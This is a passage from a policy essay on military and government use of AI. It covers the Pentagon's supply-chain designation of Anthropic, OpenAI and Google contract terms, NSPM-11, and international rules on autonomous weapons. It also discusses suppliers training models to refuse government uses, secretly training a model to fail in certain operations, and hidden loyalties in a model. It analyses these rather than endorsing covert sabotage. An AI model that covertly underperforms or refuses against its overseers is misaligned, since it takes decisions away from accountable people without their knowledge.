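The majority worried that Anthropic could train a future model to refuse uses that its contract terms prohibit. In Judge Gregory Katsas's words, a "critical defense system" might then "fail to engage".

The evidence that this was likely is weaker. The majority relied partly on Claude's past refusals of government requests, the best documented of which involved the public health agency, which was using the commercial version. The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that dispute began with a comment from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that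 Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She wrote that future contractors must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

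Henderson's warning seems right, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The ruling could also discourage a useful protection against coups. If a supplier trained a military model to refuse unlawful orders on its own initiative, officials could call that a manipulation of the product. The Pentagon could remove this problem by asking for such refusals in its contracts.

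### Where the dispute stands

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It cannot enforce the wider boycott, because Lin's permanent injunction is still in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

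On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear it.

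Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything the company refused to allow. Other parts of the government have been less strict. According to news reports in April, the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

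### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It published some of the terms, which let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but forbid using them to direct autonomous weapons without human control where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

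The weapons term adds little to the existing rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and its weapons directive does not require a person to approve each attack. If officials approved a drone that hunts tanks without radio contact, the term probably would not stop them from using OpenAI's models in it. However, a model that runs only in the cloud would be of little use to such a drone.

OpenAI's surveillance term is stronger. After public criticism, the company and the Pentagon added wording in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This could rule out the search of the protesters' phones, which existing law might allow. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the protection depends heavily on how "intentional" is interpreted, because an analyst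 could collect information about Americans while officially looking for someone else.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater", though he runs a rival company and is not neutral. On paper, OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had, because a company that provides a model through the cloud can change its safety systems. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, this control could presumably make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too if it fell out with the Pentagon.

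Google has moved from refusing some military work to accepting it. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

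In April 2026, press reports said Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. If the reports are accurate, Google kept little power to enforce these stated intentions.

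### The contract rules in NSPM-11

While both court cases were pending, the President turned the Pentagon's position into policy. His June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, contains two contract rules that address the dispute with Anthropic.

One rule is that suppliers must not be able to disable or degrade an AI system without the government's approval. A company that could switch off an army's software would have power over the army, and so would a hacker or foreign spy who got into the company's computers. The rule also makes it harder for an executive to use a military system for a coup.

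But the rule removes a possible emergency safeguard. If a president sent automated forces against the legislature, the company that built their software could not lawfully have kept a way to stop them. An off-switch would be better held by a court, or by several senior officials who have to agree, than by a chief executive. The rule would do less harm if the government created such a switch.

The rule may change little for models like Claude Gov, since Anthropic already had no way to interfere with an installed copy. It matters more for models that run in a supplier's cloud. A company might also struggle to tell whether an update that makes a model more cautious would count as degrading it.

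Under the other rule, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their AI. Agencies can get waivers of up to one year, which would help an agency that depends on a model it cannot quickly replace, as the Pentagon depended on Claude during the war with Iran.

This rule looks easier to defend in court than Hegseth's boycott, because it concerns the government's own purchases, where Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose. It may still do more to discourage refusals, because every supplier knows in advance that it will lose the contract if it objects repeatedly, while a boycott of one company depends on a minister's anger.

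### Should a company have a say?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once it is embedded in military systems. He wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war.

Someone who distrusts the Pentagon can still accept this argument, because nobody elected Amodei, and a different chief executive might refuse to support a war that Congress had authorised, or set terms that suited the company's investors. Companies also change their policies, as Google did, so protections that depend on those policies can disappear without a vote.

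Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who used to work at the CIA and the Pentagon, agrees that a private company should not decide the rules, but she has asked Congress to set some of the limits. Her position is much stronger than the view that any lawful use is fine, because it deals with the possibility that the law is out of date.

Congress had not passed such limits by early December. Until it does, "all lawful uses" means whatever existing law allows, and the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what that is, sometimes in secret. If a programme is secret, a supplier that knows about it and refuses to take part may be the only check on it.

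How a supplier refuses also matters. A company that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, while one that secretly trains a model to fail in certain operations takes a decision away from the government without telling it. The Pentagon has every reason to ban such secret training and inspect models for it, but far less reason to punish openly stated limits with anything more than the loss of the contract.

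### When several suppliers compete

Buying from several companies can protect a government against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but it also makes each company's refusal less likely to stop the government. Suppose four companies could build a tool for tracking protesters, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, the government will find a willing supplier about a third of the time (1 − 0.9^4).

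Companies watch what happens to their competitors, so the government's measures against Anthropic give others a reason to agree to its demands before anyone threatens them. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and over a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

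Anthropic survived, helped by a court order it obtained within three weeks of suing. When it sold shares to the public in November, CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion. A small company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon could not take the same risk.

An AI company's refusal has more force when the company is hard to replace. Hegseth wanted Claude enough to consider compelling Anthropic to provide it, and the government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos after calling the company a security risk. A company's leverage shrinks as competitors catch up. Governments can also download publicly released models and run them without the developer's help.

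Companies would have more influence if they all kept the same limits, though competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to refuse a customer. Their employees may find it easier to act together. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. But after Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that the Pentagon uses today.

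Even when another supplier steps in, a refusal can delay a programme and start a public debate about it. The public learned a lot about the Pentagon's demands because Anthropic refused them and went to court. OpenAI's surveillance term also became stricter after people read the first version. Most companies' classified contracts remain unpublished, so the public cannot tell which limits the companies asked for or gave up.

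## What other states and international law require

American contracts and laws do little to restrain other governments. Most have promised in a treaty to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, but only a few are known to do so regularly.

### The duty to review new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and India never joined it, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

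In a typical review, military lawyers first establish what the weapon does and how the army expects to use it. They check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as not using it in towns.

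For the imaginary drone that hunts tanks in a valley, the lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank. That error rate depends on where the army uses the drone, which could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a suburb, so the lawyers need test results for each kind of place.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. Researchers have usually counted fewer than 20 states with a regular review procedure, though others may review weapons secretly or case by case.

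The drafters had in mind weapons that stay the same after approval. A shell that passed its review ten years ago still does what it did then, but engineers may retrain a drone's software every week. If a review takes three months, the version it approves will be about a dozen versions behind the one in use. The article does not say how much a weapon must change before it counts as new.

Lawyers could instead approve a range of uses, with fixed types of target and a maximum error rate, and carry out another review only when an update goes beyond those limits. The army would still have to test every update to find out whether it does.

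States can argue that software that only suggests targets is not a weapon and so does not need an Article 36 review. Neither an Article 36 review nor the Pentagon's own review covers how many people must agree before someone uses a weapon.

### AI laws that leave out national security

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known general law on AI, but Article 2(3) exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies.

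The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore applies when an army lends its facial recognition system to the police for ordinary crimes. It does not apply to a system used only by an intelligence agency and only for national security, even if the cameras watch the same street. Governments have some freedom to decide what counts as national security, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that labelling a measure "national security" does not automatically put it outside EU law.

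The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The United States, Britain and Israel were among the first to sign. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes defence, without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

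These exclusions made the agreements possible, because few governments would let a foreign regulator inspect their secret systems. They also exempt the agencies best placed to misuse AI against a legislature or an opposition party.

Laws that predate AI still cover some of its uses. In war, armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever software they use. At home, human rights treaties protect privacy and life, and courts can enforce them against spy agencies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of messages had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved it. But the case had taken eight years, far longer than a government using AI to take power would need, and by then Parliament had already replaced the law in question.

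### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), a meeting in November 2023 gave the treaty's expert group its latest task, which was to agree on the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature". This meant governments would discuss what the rules should contain before deciding whether they would be binding.

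The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The imaginary drone would fit this description.

The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair summarised the text a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The text calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and ways to hold people responsible.

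States still disagreed widely despite the agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute and removed important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing debate. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken the text.

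During one week of talks in March, the number of governments ready to negotiate a treaty from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of all parties. The convention works by consensus, so majority support is not enough.

At the November review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in a video message for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel led to a weaker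 result, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are fair. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, so states that opposed this got a shorter timetable and kept the possibility of a treaty. But in 2028 any party can still refuse to make the result binding.

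The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so its resolutions can show what most states want, but they cannot make the rules binding. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, in which every member has a seat, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The full Assembly usually votes on such texts in December. Its previous resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to 6, with seven abstentions.

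The vote total has barely changed since 2023, when the committee approved a resolution by 164 to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The American position has changed a lot. In 2023 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, though that text was easier to accept because it mainly asked for a report.

Even a strict treaty might not protect people from their own government. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers wars between states and civil wars, but an amendment agreed in 2001 excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A rule made under the convention would probably not apply to a president who sent autonomous weapons against a crowd outside parliament. Human rights law would apply, but it has no specific rule on autonomous weapons.

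### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to make progress outside the UN, through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third was in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only about a third of the attending countries endorsed its declaration at the time, and the United States and China declined, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Delegates told her that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

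More than 50 states endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. The Spanish government's list for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Britain, Ukraine and South Korea. Israel and Russia are also missing, but the list does not show whether anyone asked them to sign.

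Governments sometimes prefer their own promises to texts written by others. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. In December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Because the resolution covered communications systems as well as launch decisions, the three states could oppose it without breaking their promise, and they remained free to decide what that promise meant.

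### Oversight in Britain, Israel and China

With so little binding international law on military AI, most of the checks on it are domestic.

| | United Kingdom | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews military AI | Defence ministry lawyers and officials | Mainly the armed forces' own lawyers | Bodies under the party's military leadership |
| What the government publishes | General AI policies, but not individual weapon reviews | Occasional statements | A total defence budget and diplomatic papers |
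| Can the legislature stop a programme? | Yes, but the government usually controls the majority | Yes, with the same problem | Only on paper |
| Can a court stop one? | It can make ministers reconsider an unlawful decision | It has restricted surveillance | Almost certainly not |

**Britain** publishes more than most countries about its rules for military AI. A 2024 defence ministry policy requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI projects and manage their risks. But the government declined a House of Lords committee's 2023 request to define autonomous weapons.

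Britain's House of Commons can refuse to fund a weapon, but it last rejected a spending estimate in 1919, over a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. Its strongest power, which the US Congress lacks, is to remove the government in a vote of no confidence. Such a vote succeeds only if some of the government's own supporters turn against it.

Parliament also has an older protection against a military takeover. Since 1689, the law that lets the armed forces discipline soldiers has needed Parliament's regular approval, and today it lapses unless Parliament renews it. If it lapsed, officers would struggle to punish soldiers who disobeyed, but an army of machines would keep obeying.

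British courts rarely interfere in defence policy, but they can force ministers to make a decision again. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had approved arms sales to Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because it had not properly assessed past breaches of the law of war in Yemen. Ministers stopped granting new licences for about a year, then carried out the assessment and started granting licences again. Judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect.

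**Israel's** Supreme Court has an unusually direct role in security matters. People, including Palestinians in the occupied territories, can petition it without going through a lower court first. In March 2020 the government allowed the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to track the phones of people with COVID-19. The following month the court ruled that the tracking could not continue without a law authorizing it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one, and in 2021 the court limited the tracking mostly to patients who would not tell health officials whom they had met.

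That is good evidence that a court can restrict a spy agency's technology while the agency is using it. But the public knew about the tracking, and it affected Israeli voters. Israeli judges have been much more reluctant to intervene in military operations, and there seems to be no public ruling on targeting programs such as Lavender. A Knesset committee examines the details of the defence budget behind closed doors, and military censors can stop the press from publishing secrets.

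**China** has no comparable outside check. Its armed forces belong to the Communist Party and answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The national legislature approves a defence budget every year and has never rejected one. Chinese law bars courts from hearing lawsuits over acts of state in national defence. Article 36 requires China to review new weapons, but China appears not to have published how it does this.

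In 2022 China told the UN expert group that it would accept a ban on autonomous weapons that combined five features, including learning by themselves and being impossible to stop after launch. An army could avoid such a ban by adding an off-switch. Excélsior quotes a French researcher, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls China's position deliberately ambiguous because it supports a binding treaty only once conditions are ripe.

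Xi supervises China's military leaders, and has dismissed several of the most senior generals since 2023, but nobody outside the party leadership supervises him. The army's human soldiers and officers are probably a more important limit on his power than any Chinese institution, and automation would weaken that limit.

### Checking whether other states comply

Inspectors could count weapons under the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Missiles have to be built in factories and are too large to hide easily.

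Autonomy is much harder to inspect, because an army could switch a drone to autonomous use after the inspectors leave. Examining the software would help only if the inspectors knew it was the version the army used in battle. No army wants to show a rival its code either, because the rival might find a way to defeat the drone.

One proposal is to monitor computing power, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how this could work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that a state could not secretly build a second supply.

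Inspecting how much computing power is used to train AI models might reveal a secret national project to build the most capable AI. It would do little about drones, because the software they use to recognise tanks needs far fewer chips to train. Inspectors would also need to see what a model had learned, not just how much computing power its training had used.

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to monitor the use of the weapons themselves. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command, and send a digital fingerprint of it to an international body. If investigators later questioned a strike, the army would hand over the record for them to check against the fingerprint. This would expose any later change to the record, but the army could still leave an attack out or fake the record from the start.

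Incident channels require less trust between governments. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, and they met every year to discuss incidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. If a drone crossed a border because of a software fault, its owner could say so before the other side retaliated. A government could call a deliberate attack an accident, but a record of past calls would make repeated lies less believable. Such a channel could help prevent a war, though it would not show what weapons either side had built.

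### Does restraint help closed societies?

Opponents of binding rules argue that closed societies would cheat while open ones complied. Journalists, courts and legislators can expose an American or British violation, but a Chinese or Russian programme might stay hidden for years. If nobody can inspect the software, a treaty might restrain only the states that already intended to comply.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 while the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme going, but the United States did not lose a war as a result. Giving up autonomous drones would be riskier because they are useful in ordinary battles. An army without them could lose if its enemy jammed the radio links to its remotely piloted drones.

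That is a strong argument against a democracy banning all autonomous weapons by itself, but a weaker one against the Red Cross's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Armies already have reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which might attack their own troops. A ban on targeting people would disadvantage them more, particularly against infantry.

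The votes also don't divide neatly between open and closed societies. In October, the United States and Israel voted with Russia, North Korea and Belarus. Ukraine, which relies on drones to fight a larger enemy, still endorsed the A Coruña declaration, though the declaration is voluntary and endorsing it required little.

The argument barely applies to limits on what a government may do at home. A democracy could ban the use of autonomous weapons against its own citizens and still keep all of them for war. A rival state without such a ban would gain no battlefield advantage from its absence.
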